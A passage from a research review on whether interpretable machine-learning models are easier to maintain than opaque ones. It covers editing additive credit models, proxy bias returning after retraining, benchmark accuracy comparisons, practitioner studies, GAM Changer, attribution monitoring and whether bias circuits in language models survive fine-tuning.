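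Rudin is probably too optimistic about diagnosing faults. She writes that a neural network's reliance on the word "portable" printed on X-rays would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explained one. But in the census experiment, data scientists missed most of the planted faults, although about half of the scientists had a readable model, and reporters could not readily explain why the bias of Amsterdam's readable model had reversed.

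A more ambitious proposal is to have learning algorithms write their models as source code. Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, hoped that people could then "learn, verify, and refine them as programs". An engineer might find a faulty line, rewrite it and rerun the program's tests. Juliano had no working system, and expected early versions to produce functions with meaningless names and numbered parameters. He accepted that source code nobody can understand is "just another type of opaque model". The parts of the program must therefore also correspond to things that people recognise.

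Some engineering guides give similar advice. SE-ML's *Employ Interpretable Models When Possible*, from a catalogue of good practice, recommends interpretable models wherever they are competitive, because developers who understand how a system fails can fix it faster. Like Juliano, it gives reasons for this but no measurements.

### Removing a penalty from an additive model

The case for the second premise is clearest when an engineer has to change one thing. Suppose the bank now uses an additive model that gives each applicant's log-odds of approval, and that it penalises people who live in one district, area N:

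log-odds = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + … − 0.6 × (lives in area N)

Before setting the −0.6 to zero, an engineer can work out how the change will affect everyone's odds of approval. Every resident's log-odds will rise by 0.6, which multiplies their odds by e^0.6, or about 1.82. A resident who had a 50% chance of approval will have 65%, and one who had 80% will have 88%. Everyone else's odds will stay the same because the term was already zero for them.

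The engineer still has to edit the model carefully. If the software centres its curves, as in the pneumonia model, and 10% of applicants live in area N, the term will be −0.54 for residents and +0.06 for everyone else. Setting the whole curve to zero would then lower other people's odds by about 6%, so the engineer should give residents +0.06 instead. The engineer should also check any term that combines area N with another input. If the bank has a fixed amount to lend, approving more residents means refusing other people whose scores have not changed.

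Suppose instead that the bank uses an opaque model, and the engineer deletes the input for area N and retrains. All the model's parameters may change, so anyone's score could go up or down. The penalty may also return through correlated inputs, such as the branch where people applied, and the engineer could not tell which ones by reading the network.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because one model is edited and the other is retrained. The bank could instead keep its opaque model and enter "elsewhere" as the address on every application, which would also leave other people's scores unchanged. But the effect on residents would vary with their other details, so the engineer would have no single figure like 1.82 to check. The model might also behave unpredictably with unfamiliar combinations, such as someone from elsewhere whose branch and employer are both in area N. The additive model's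 advantage is that the edit changes every resident's log-odds by the same known amount.

### How retraining can bring the penalty back

The advantage may last only until the bank retrains the additive model. Suppose the engineer deletes the input for area N and fits the model again to the same records. The model also has an input for applying at the Station Road branch, and that input previously had a weight of zero. Of 1,000 past applicants, 100 used that branch, and 80 of them lived in area N, compared with 20 of the other 900.

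In ordinary linear regression, the branch would take on part of the missing weight, in proportion to how much more common residents are among its applicants:

new branch weight = 0 − 0.6 × (80/100 − 20/900) ≈ −0.47

The formula is only approximate for log-odds, and it assumes that no other input carries information about the area. Even so, another input now carries most of the penalty, which applies to 80 of the 100 residents and to 20 people who live elsewhere. The model is still fully readable, but its weights are as entangled as Sculley and colleagues describe.

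Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call a similar effect "induced discrimination", which they define as a change in the influence of inputs associated with a protected attribute. They found that some leading methods for making models fairer can cause it. They propose removing the attribute's own influence while preserving the other inputs' original influence. The bank could do something similar by leaving area N in the model during training, so that its term absorbs the penalty, then setting that term to zero. It would have to repeat the edit after every retraining.

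*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) describes an older method with a similar aim. It eliminates proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than banning contentious inputs such as postcodes and credit scores. To neutralise ethnicity by training a model with it and then removing its term, a bank would need to know the ethnicity of past applicants, and many lenders don't.

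Readability makes the returning penalty easier to notice. An engineer who compares the old and new formulas will see the branch weight go from 0 to −0.47, but still has to realise that the branch is a proxy for the area. That can be difficult even in a simple model, since a proxy may consist of several terms that look harmless separately. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) presents algorithms for finding such proxies.

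### Large rule sets and engineered inputs

A model can belong to a transparent family and still be unreadable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives very long rule lists, very deep trees and models with heavily processed inputs as examples. An engineer might see that a credit model gives a weight of 0.3 to "variance of 90-day spending, rescaled by income band" and still have little idea what would happen if the weight were 0.2. Neural networks often use raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs make sense. In the paper's medical example, linear models came close to the accuracy of neural networks only by using inputs that were hard to interpret.

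Advocates can reply that they mean small models with meaningful inputs. Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and treats sparsity, the use of few terms, as a useful measure of interpretability for structured data. This answers the objection but narrows the claim to models that are harder to build. Rudin acknowledges that building them can take considerable expertise and computing time, though she thinks a flawed model costs more than this when the stakes are high. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". A bank using such a method would need the extra training time whenever it retrained its model.

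Small models can also be unstable. Rudin argues that limited data usually fit many different models about equally well. She says this is why accurate, interpretable models often exist, but also why a small change in the data may produce a completely different model. The bank's three rules could therefore be replaced by three different ones next month, and the person who approved the first set would have to start again. Linear models have an advantage here, because their training provably reaches a single solution. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, this might give people some confidence in automatic retraining.

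### Tests and monitoring instead of understanding

Engineers keep plenty of software running without fully understanding it, by testing it before release and monitoring it afterwards. If the bank measured approval rates in area N every week, it could notice if the penalty returned, whatever kind of model it used.

Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring the live system, not reading the model. They write that ordinary tests are not enough in a changing world. Engineers can compare the distributions of predictions and real outcomes, both overall and for particular groups. They can also limit how often a system takes an action and set an alert for when it exceeds that limit, for example if it suddenly refuses twice as many people as usual.

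Reading a transparent model can help catch errors that monitoring misses. A useless model that predicted the average for everyone would pass the overall comparison of predictions and outcomes. Outcomes may also arrive too late, since a bank can wait years to learn which borrowers default. In the pneumonia case, monitoring might have revealed the asthma error only after hospitals had sent vulnerable patients home, whereas a doctor could see it in the model's curves before the model was used.

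Even so, this weakens the argument about cost. The bank has to monitor a transparent model too, since reading the model's terms doesn't show how the population has changed. Transparency may save the bank some of the time it spends finding the cause of a problem and working out the effects of a fix.

### Faults outside the model

Many faults arise outside the model. Sculley and colleagues estimate that as little as 5% of the code in a mature system may do machine learning, while the rest moves data into and out of that code. The code that prepares the data can grow into what they call a "pipeline jungle", in which errors are difficult and costly to find.

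In one of their examples, a company introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its model too. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The model still relies on them for some products, so its predictions for those products fail. Predictions can also get worse when another team fixes an input that was always slightly wrong, because the model was fitted to the wrong values. In both cases, an engineer could read every term of a transparent model and find that none had changed.

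Readable models can help people find faults in data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from a single project described by one of its members, and no second team tried to do the same with an opaque model.

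### Whether transparency costs accuracy

If transparent models predict less well, the bank will get easier maintenance but also more defaults and mistaken refusals. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of loan records. In a 2018 competition run by FICO, entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and one that she helped build won a prize.

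Some recent comparisons support her. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested several methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model that Amsterdam used, had an average AUC of 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. However, 16 of the datasets were synthetic tests of how well models handle combinations of inputs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also found that the explainable boosting machine outperformed XGBoost on a public collection of regression problems, which involve predicting a quantity.

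It does less well on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give results for 99 entries, ranked by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about 91% of datasets. A second measure is how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, averaged across all of them. These are some of the results, with expected win rates calculated from the ratings:

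| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine | How much lower the best error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 71% | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

LightGBM beats the explainable boosting machine fairly often, but its margin appears modest on the second measure. The gap to Kumo-Tabular is much larger. Results also depend on the datasets. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, XGBoost's rating implies that it would beat the explainable boosting machine 84% of the time, the reverse of the result on the other regression collection.

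Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. The bank would supply past loans as examples, and the network would predict new cases without retraining. This could make some maintenance easier, because the bank could respond to drift by supplying newer loans. But the network would have no term for area N that the bank could set to zero, and it might learn the penalty from the examples.

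Rudin's claim therefore holds up better against the opaque models that were common when she made it than against the best ones of 2026. She also argues that comparisons on fixed datasets leave out the improvements people make to their data after reading a model. TabArena doesn't measure those improvements, and the evidence for them comes mostly from projects like the one in New York.

How much accuracy a team gives up also depends on which transparent model it chooses. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree, which is also transparent, scored 0.932. It is hard to know in advance which transparent method will work. Billa and colleagues compared 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for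 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will default.

Among transparent models, greater accuracy may also make a model harder to read. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, the explainable boosting machine needed far larger tables of values than the compact model he proposed. That compact model had 14 to 28 times fewer components than the opaque methods, and its average AUC was up to 1.4 points lower than theirs. A bank that wants the most accurate transparent model may therefore get one that its staff would struggle to read in full.

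## What practitioners report about maintaining models

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of repair times, costs or error rates for transparent models with those for opaque ones, which would test whether transparent models are easier to maintain. The evidence comes from interviews, surveys and a few tools, and much of it concerns explanations of opaque models.

### Explanations as a debugging aid

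*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanations. Interviewers asked them what made models hard to deploy and whether explainability would help. The interviewers asked the other 30 or so whether their organisations used explanations, what kind, and for whom.

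The data scientists who didn't use explanations of their models wanted help with maintenance. They struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain cases and which inputs they could drop. They also worried about drift, and one organisation wanted to know which drifting inputs had much effect on its model. But these were hopes for tools they had not used. Fiddler Labs, which led these interviews, sells software for explaining and monitoring models.

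In organisations that used explanations, the main users were engineers checking a model before release. One company that detects drivers' facial expressions found saliency maps useful for working out why its smile detector raised false alarms. The maps also showed that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. But the engineers could inspect only a few videos this way and found no useful way to combine the maps from 100 million frames.

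The same company made part of its system interpretable. Separate neural networks detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and a simple model combines these signs to determine whether the driver is drowsy. An engineer can see which sign caused a false alarm, but not why a network wrongly detected a yawn.

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* describes interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies. They valued explainability as a way to make models transparent, refine them and reduce bias, and often complained that there was no standard approach. Like the engineers Bhatt and colleagues interviewed, they described what explanations were for. That is weaker evidence than a record of faults found or hours saved.

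### Why teams choose readable models

Teams may also choose a readable model for reasons unrelated to maintenance. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, about how they establish, document and test what a client expects of a model. One, who builds credit models, often restricts them so that they can be explained. Customers usually prefer this, even though it makes the predictions worse. Another chooses the model with fewer inputs if it performs about as well.

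Readability may not help with every change, because engineers usually alter a trained model through its data. One interviewee gave the example of a person who withdraws consent to use their data. Removing that person's influence is hard without retraining the whole model. A bank with a four-term formula would also have to refit it, but that would take seconds, more because the formula is small than because it is readable.

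SE-ML's engineering guide recommends interpretable models even if they perform slightly worse. Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021) surveyed how many teams follow this advice and 13 other practices in *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*. They received 103 responses in three months and kept 42, after excluding people who were not in a team using machine learning or had skipped too many questions. Respondents rated their adoption of each practice on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", and could also answer that interpretable models were impossible for their purpose.

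Adoption was low overall but "slightly higher" for interpretable models, which Serban and colleagues suspect is due to laws such as the right to an explanation. With 42 self-selected respondents, the survey could not give a reliable adoption rate for the industry.

An earlier survey in the same line of research, *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), came closer to testing the maintenance argument. It asked 313 practitioners which of 29 practices they followed and related their answers to effects they perceived, such as better software quality. However, the 29 practices did not include interpretable models, which the researchers added to their list later.

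### Explanations that need maintenance themselves

Explanations can also create maintenance work. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and listed 57 software qualities that explainability might help or harm. They discussed the list in a workshop with seven requirements engineers, only one of whom was a practitioner.

Chazette and colleagues found arguments that explanations make a system easier to maintain, and others that they make it harder. Explanations give developers information about a model's logic, which helps them find and fix faults. But the software that generates explanations must also be maintained. If lending rules change, for example, a bank may have to update its explanation module as well as its model. The researchers also list higher development costs and greater difficulty in adapting or extending the system.

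Most of these drawbacks come from having separate explanation software. A transparent model avoids them if its own terms serve as the explanation. The review supports Rudin's complaint that a post hoc explanation leaves a team with two models to troubleshoot. It doesn't show how large the drawbacks are, because Chazette and colleagues collected arguments from the literature and did not measure effects. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022), a follow-up, adds that explainability can help or harm a given quality depending on how developers design it.

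*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives a small example of this extra work. The researchers found a problem while developing their software and wrote an automated test to guard against it. The test applies LIME to a model in which one input always raises the prediction, and checks that LIME gives that input a positive weight. A bank that relied on LIME to diagnose faults would need similar tests. Without them, its engineers might try to fix a model that was working correctly.

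### A measure of maintainability that ignores the model's form

One way around the reliance on opinion would be to score maintainability directly. Habibullah and colleagues, who define maintainability for machine learning systems, propose two such measures. Both concern modularity, or how separable the parts of a system are. For each file of code, their coupling measure is

coupling = (other code files it depends on) + (data and model files it depends on)

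A file that uses three other code files, one dataset and one trained model scores 5. A high score means a change elsewhere is more likely to require a change in the file. The other measure, cohesion, is the share of pairs of functions in a file that are connected, for example because they use the same variable, dataset or model.

Habibullah and colleagues tried these measures on the ten most popular GitHub projects with the "ML" tag. Coupling was above average in the code that trains models and the code that connects them to the rest of the system. This is consistent with Sculley and colleagues' warning about tangled software around a model.

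Neither measure includes interpretability. If an engineer replaced a neural network with an additive model stored in a file of the same name, the coupling score would stay at 5. Habibullah and colleagues leave measuring the effect of explainability to future work. The ten projects would have been poorly suited to measuring it, since they all process images or language, where opaque models are standard.

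### Editing a curve with GAM Changer

GAM Changer is the best-documented tool for changing a transparent model by hand. Wang, Kale and colleagues built it for generalised additive models and describe it in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). Caruana, who led the 2015 pneumonia study, is one of its developers.

The user opens the curve for one input and selects the part that looks wrong. The program can draw a straight line across that part, level it to match one end, set it to zero, or make it only rise or only fall. To make a curve only rise, it uses isotonic regression, which removes every dip with as little change as possible. Suppose three neighbouring age bands have risk scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, with 30 patients in the second band and 10 in the third. The program replaces the last two scores with their weighted average, (30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.575, and leaves the first unchanged.

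After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy, either for everyone or for a chosen group. It also shows what the affected people have in common and saves each version with a note so users can undo a change.

A doctor on the team used GAM Changer to edit a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F, although there is no medical reason for it to be higher there than at 95°F. The doctor replaced the peak with a straight line. The predicted risk also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The doctor levelled the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

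The team also edited the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the jump in risk at age 86, and raised the risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to about the level of people 30 years younger. In the sample of 5,000 patients they used to check the edits, the change for the over-100s affected 28 people and produced two more false alarms, lowering accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women. As with the asthma term, only medical knowledge can settle whether the edit was right, however small the loss of accuracy.

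Wang and colleagues also had seven data scientists try the program on a model of loan repayment, in sessions of about an hour. The researchers recruited all seven through a website for users of an additive-model library, so the participants already worked with such models. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings were 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment.

The participants disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five participants found this reasonable because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score for low debt anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant preferred retraining a model until it learned sensible patterns, and another worried that anyone could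 add whatever relationship they liked.

Editing was also already common among the seven people interviewed. All of them had seen implausible patterns in their models, and some had to remove them because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants. One had set up software that smooths curves automatically, and said that removing small bumps and making curves only rise or only fall had improved accuracy after release. This is a maintenance benefit, but the evidence for it is one person's recollection, without figures.

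Wang and colleagues measured ease of use and changes in accuracy. They did not measure how long repairs took or compare them with repairs to an opaque model. Their examples concern edits made before release. They planned a long-term study of the edited sepsis model in a hospital. The saved notes would help a team repeat its edits after retraining.

### Monitoring a model through its attributions

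GAM Changer works only on additive models, but engineers can use attributions to monitor almost any model after release. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial service that does this and also monitors a model's inputs, its accuracy and differences between groups.

To monitor attributions, a bank would first calculate Shapley values for a set of applicants at launch and average their sizes for each input, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. It would repeat this regularly with new applicants and compare the two rankings. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) gives a formula for the comparison:

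nDCG = DCG / iDCG, where DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here f′ᵢ is the input now ranked in position i, and a is the importance it had at launch. iDCG is the same sum with the inputs in their original order. A result of 1 means that the ranking has not changed, and a result below 0.90 triggers an alert. In an invented example, the inputs' shares of the total importance change as follows:

| Input | At launch | Now |
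|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50% | 40% |
| Income | 30% | 20% |
| Years in current job | 15% | 10% |
| Postcode | 5% | 30% |

In the original order, the sum is 0.50/1 + 0.30/1.585 + 0.15/2 + 0.05/2.322 = 0.786. Postcode has moved from fourth place to second, so the sum is now 0.50/1 + 0.05/1.585 + 0.30/2 + 0.15/2.322 = 0.746. The ratio is 0.746/0.786 = 0.95, so the bank receives no alert, even though postcode's share is six times what it was. If postcode had moved to first place, the ratio would have been 0.74 and the bank would have received an alert.

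The formula misses the change because it uses only the order of the inputs and weights each one by its importance at launch. This is a serious drawback for detecting bias, since a proxy that mattered little at launch can become much more influential without triggering an alert. Amazon's service can also track inputs individually, but the bank would have to think to set a limit for postcode. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes comparing the full distributions of attributions, which might detect the change without such a limit.

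Monitoring accuracy is more direct but slower, since defaults take time to appear. Monitoring inputs gives an immediate warning and is good for catching errors such as a supplier switching from feet to inches, but it can also raise alarms about inputs that hardly affect the model. Attributions are available just as quickly and give more weight to the inputs the model relies on. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) cites a test on synthetic data in which monitoring attributions could work better than monitoring inputs. It also warns that attributions may be unreliable on drifted data, which is when the bank would need them.

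A more basic limitation of attributions is that their averages can change only if the applicants do, because the model treats identical applicants identically until someone retrains it. If a recession makes a formerly safe occupation risky but the same kinds of people apply, defaults will rise while the attributions stay the same. Monitoring the inputs would miss this too. If Amsterdam's bias reversed between the test and the pilot because investigators had changed how they judged cases, neither method would have detected it.

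Attributions can also stay stable when the inputs do change. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained two kinds of opaque model on several datasets, including the COMPAS records and German credit data. They altered the test data, mostly by adding random noise, and ran the models on it without retraining. They report that attributions could stay the same while the models became less reliable and false positives rose sharply for protected groups. This is plausible because noise in every input can make predictions worse without changing which inputs matter most.

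Monitoring the inputs did not always work either. A method that checked each input separately missed a subtle shift in age in the COMPAS data. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommend combining several monitors, including one that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence in its predictions, and auditing the model if any raises an alarm. This should catch more problems, but each added monitor can also raise false alarms.

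Attribution monitoring does little to support the case for transparent models, because it was designed to work on opaque ones. It may be unnecessary for the simplest transparent models. With a linear formula, the bank can multiply each input's change by its weight to see how the scores will move.

### The costs that researchers have measured

Researchers have measured some drawbacks of transparent models, but not the maintenance time these models are supposed to save. Billa and colleagues found that one method of building very small decision trees took up to 100 times as long as the ordinary method. Transparent models can also be less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, an additive model had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the opaque model.

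The difficulty of maintaining opaque models is mostly asserted rather than tested. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compares a readable score for hospital patients' risk of falling with XGBoost, which predicted better. The paper says XGBoost needs specialised expertise for ongoing maintenance, but presents this as a practical consideration, not a finding of the comparison.

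*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compares errors in models that judge the emotion of a piece of music. When the researchers altered the recordings to mislead the models, the interpretable model tended to make smaller errors than the ordinary opaque ones. Training the opaque models on altered recordings also made them more robust. Models that resist tampering might need fewer repairs, but ordinary drift is a different problem.

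Recent studies of practitioners have addressed other questions. *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2025) combines interviews with eight experienced engineers and a larger survey to examine how engineers understand sustainability, what they do about it and what gets in their way. In *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), Obaidi, Droste and colleagues timed six requirements engineers, who took 23.5% less time to write requirements for explanations when using a new tool. The engineers were specifying what a system should explain, not repairing a model.

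A similar experiment could test the maintenance argument. Researchers could give some teams an additive model and others an opaque model with explanations, both trained on data with the same planted faults. They could record how long each team took to find and fix the faults, and how many other predictions the fixes changed. The closest existing evidence is the census experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, in which charts of a readable model gave no clear advantage over Shapley charts, but it covered only diagnosis. A test of maintenance would also have to run through several rounds of retraining, to see whether the faults came back and whether the teams noticed.

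## Whether findings about a model's internals survive an update

Researchers have studied whether an account of a model's internals still holds after the model changes, but no one appears to have followed a repaired model through several rounds of retraining. Suppose an analyst at the bank finds that a language model gives lower scores to applicants from one country, and traces the bias to a few hundred connections in the network. The bank then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on new text. If the bias now runs through other connections, a fix aimed at the old ones may do nothing, and the bank would have to update the analyst's explanation as well as maintain the model.

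### Tracing bias to connections

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for such connections in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. The models completed sentences such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities, and sentences about workers in 320 professions. For nationalities, the bias score was the total probability of positive words among the ten most likely next words; for professions, it used stereotypically male words instead. A model that praised every nationality equally would get a high score, so the nationality score measures tone more than unequal treatment.

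Their method, edge attribution patching, ranks edges, the connections that carry information from one component to a later one. An edge's importance is how much the bias score changes when the edge takes its value from an altered sentence. The researchers altered sentences by replacing "Afghan" with "Emirati", a nationality for which they had seen no bias, or "doctor" with "broadcaster". GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama 2 about 1.6 million, so they estimated the effects from gradients, as in SHIFT.

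Chandna et al. conclude that the bias is in a small part of each network. But cutting the bias score by 90% required removing about 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large.

They then fine-tuned the models either on texts favourable to every nationality (or to men) or on Shakespeare. In all three models, both kinds of fine-tuning noticeably changed which edges ranked highest. The researchers report that fine-tuning on Shakespeare did not change the models' bias, which means that roughly the same bias now depended on a different set of edges.

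Rewording a sentence could have a similar effect. Putting "As expected," in front of the sentences about nationality changed most of the top edges. The edges for gender were more consistent across two sentences about professions, but overlapped little with those for nationality.

To reduce the bias, Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2 with those from altered sentences. They also tested how well the models could still judge grammar and find names in a text. Some of the changes were:

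| Model and sentence | Bias | Judging grammar | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Large, "Afghan people are so" | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama 2, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| Llama 2, "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

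The side effects ranged from severe to almost none. The researchers reported no comparison with randomly chosen edges, so disturbing any set of edges may cause some of the same damage.

### "Localized, unstable, and entangled"

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison in October. The study used the same three models and Llama 3 8B to compare 660 prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" with versions that said "they". The bias score was the probability of happy words minus that of unhappy ones. All four models wrote more positive continuations for "we" than for "they". Each adjective in the title refers to a separate measurement.

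*Localized* means that a few edges account for most of the attribution score. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top 5% of edges eliminated at least 90% of that score. The behaviour itself looks less localized. Replacing the activations on the top 5% of edges lowered GPT-2 Small's measured bias by only 5.7%. In another test, the researchers kept only the top 30 edges, and their figures imply that these reproduced 14% to 39% of the bias, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

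Stability here means the share of the top 300 edges that remained in the top 300 after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its edges for "we" and 88% for "they". GPT-2 Large kept only 10% for "they", and Llama 2 kept 2% (six edges) for "we". Llama 3 kept about half.

The pattern was different after fine-tuning meant to reduce the bias. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its edges, while Llama 3 kept none of its edges for "we" prompts but 84% of those in a ranking that combined "we" and "they" prompts. The Llama 3 figures are hard to reconcile unless the "they" prompts dominate the combined ranking. A fixed cutoff may also exaggerate the changes, since edges on either side of it, such as those ranked 290th and 310th, could have almost the same score.

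Prama and colleagues take the result for GPT-2 Small to mean that debiasing can change a model's behaviour without changing which edges matter most. The Shakespeare experiment with nationalities suggested that the edges can also change while the bias stays the same. Comparing the top edges before and after an update is therefore a poor way to tell whether a bias has gone.

*Entangled* means that removing the bias edges also harmed other abilities. Replacing the activations on the top 1% of edges reduced the bias by 3% in GPT-2 Small to 36% in Llama 3. Replacing the same number of random edges reduced it by 2% to 10%, so the method found edges that matter more than most for the bias. But replacing random edges often did more damage to other abilities. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy at choosing a sensible ending for a passage fell by 24% with the bias edges and 29% with random ones. The harm from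 removing the bias edges is therefore weak evidence that the bias is entangled with language ability, because replacing almost any edges seems to harm the model.

### When only the prompt changes

A company may rewrite its prompts far more often than it replaces its model. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested whether an edit to a model's internals still works when the prompt changes. They had Google's Gemma 2B decide on university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white.

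They looked for a "race subspace", a group of directions that together carry the race the model infers from a name. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for two applicants and P picks out the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, then

h₁′ = (h₁ − Ph₁) + Ph₂

gives the first applicant the second one's inferred race and leaves everything else alone. Training adjusts P until the model decides as it would if the first applicant had the second one's name. The best subspace for admissions achieved this in 85% of test cases. It used 500 of the 2,048 available dimensions, so it was not a very precise location.

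To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of each applicant's representation that lies in the subspace with the average over all races. Their bias score is 0 if the model always makes the same decision about applicants who differ only in race, and 50 if it always accepts two races and rejects the other two. The edit lowered the score from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. Acceptance rates rose by 5 percentage points for admissions and 2 for hiring. Instructions not to discriminate had either increased Gemma's bias or made it reject many more applicants, in some cases all of them.

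They then applied a subspace from the original admissions prompts to three other settings:

| New setting | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 → 2.7 | +4 points |
| Applicant's details in a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | −37 points |
| Race stated in the prompt | 22.3 → 4.8 | +21 points |

The edit worked for hiring, but with the bulleted list, the bias score fell mainly because the model now rejected about 96% of applicants. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole layer's activations reduced the bias almost as much, so the improvement may have had little to do with the race subspace. Results transferred even less well for a second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B.

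Karvonen and Marks found directions that carried over from synthetic scenarios to real résumés. They edited one direction at every layer and position, while Nguyen and Tan edited many dimensions at one layer and only at the last word of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks also used larger models. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

### Carrying features to a new version

Autoencoder features may last longer than rankings of edges. That would save a lot of work, since *Group-SAE* (2024) estimates that interpreting them can cost up to thousands of dollars, even with automated methods. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, reports that autoencoders trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as those trained on that version. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of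 existing features and adds some new ones. If so, a model could keep its features and still route a bias through different edges.

Compressing a model can do more harm. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied existing autoencoders to models after deleting some of the models' weights. In the full Gemma 3 1B, the autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance unexplained. Deleting half the weights raised this to 2.4% with one method and 7.7% with another. The second method also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5, so a feature that an auditor relied on might stop activating.

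A good reconstruction doesn't show that the same features still drive a bias, but an old autoencoder can help identify what changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses one to find the features that fine-tuning disrupted, on the reasoning that the autoencoder stays fixed, so any difference must come from the model. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems mainly affected a small subset of features. If other updates are similar, a maintainer could recheck only the affected features.

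The old autoencoder may have no feature for something the model has just learned, in which case the new information would end up in the error term. Training a new autoencoder avoids this, but *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that interpretability can vary between training runs. A more direct test for bias would be to fine-tune the model behind the biography classifier and see whether removing the same 55 features still worked.

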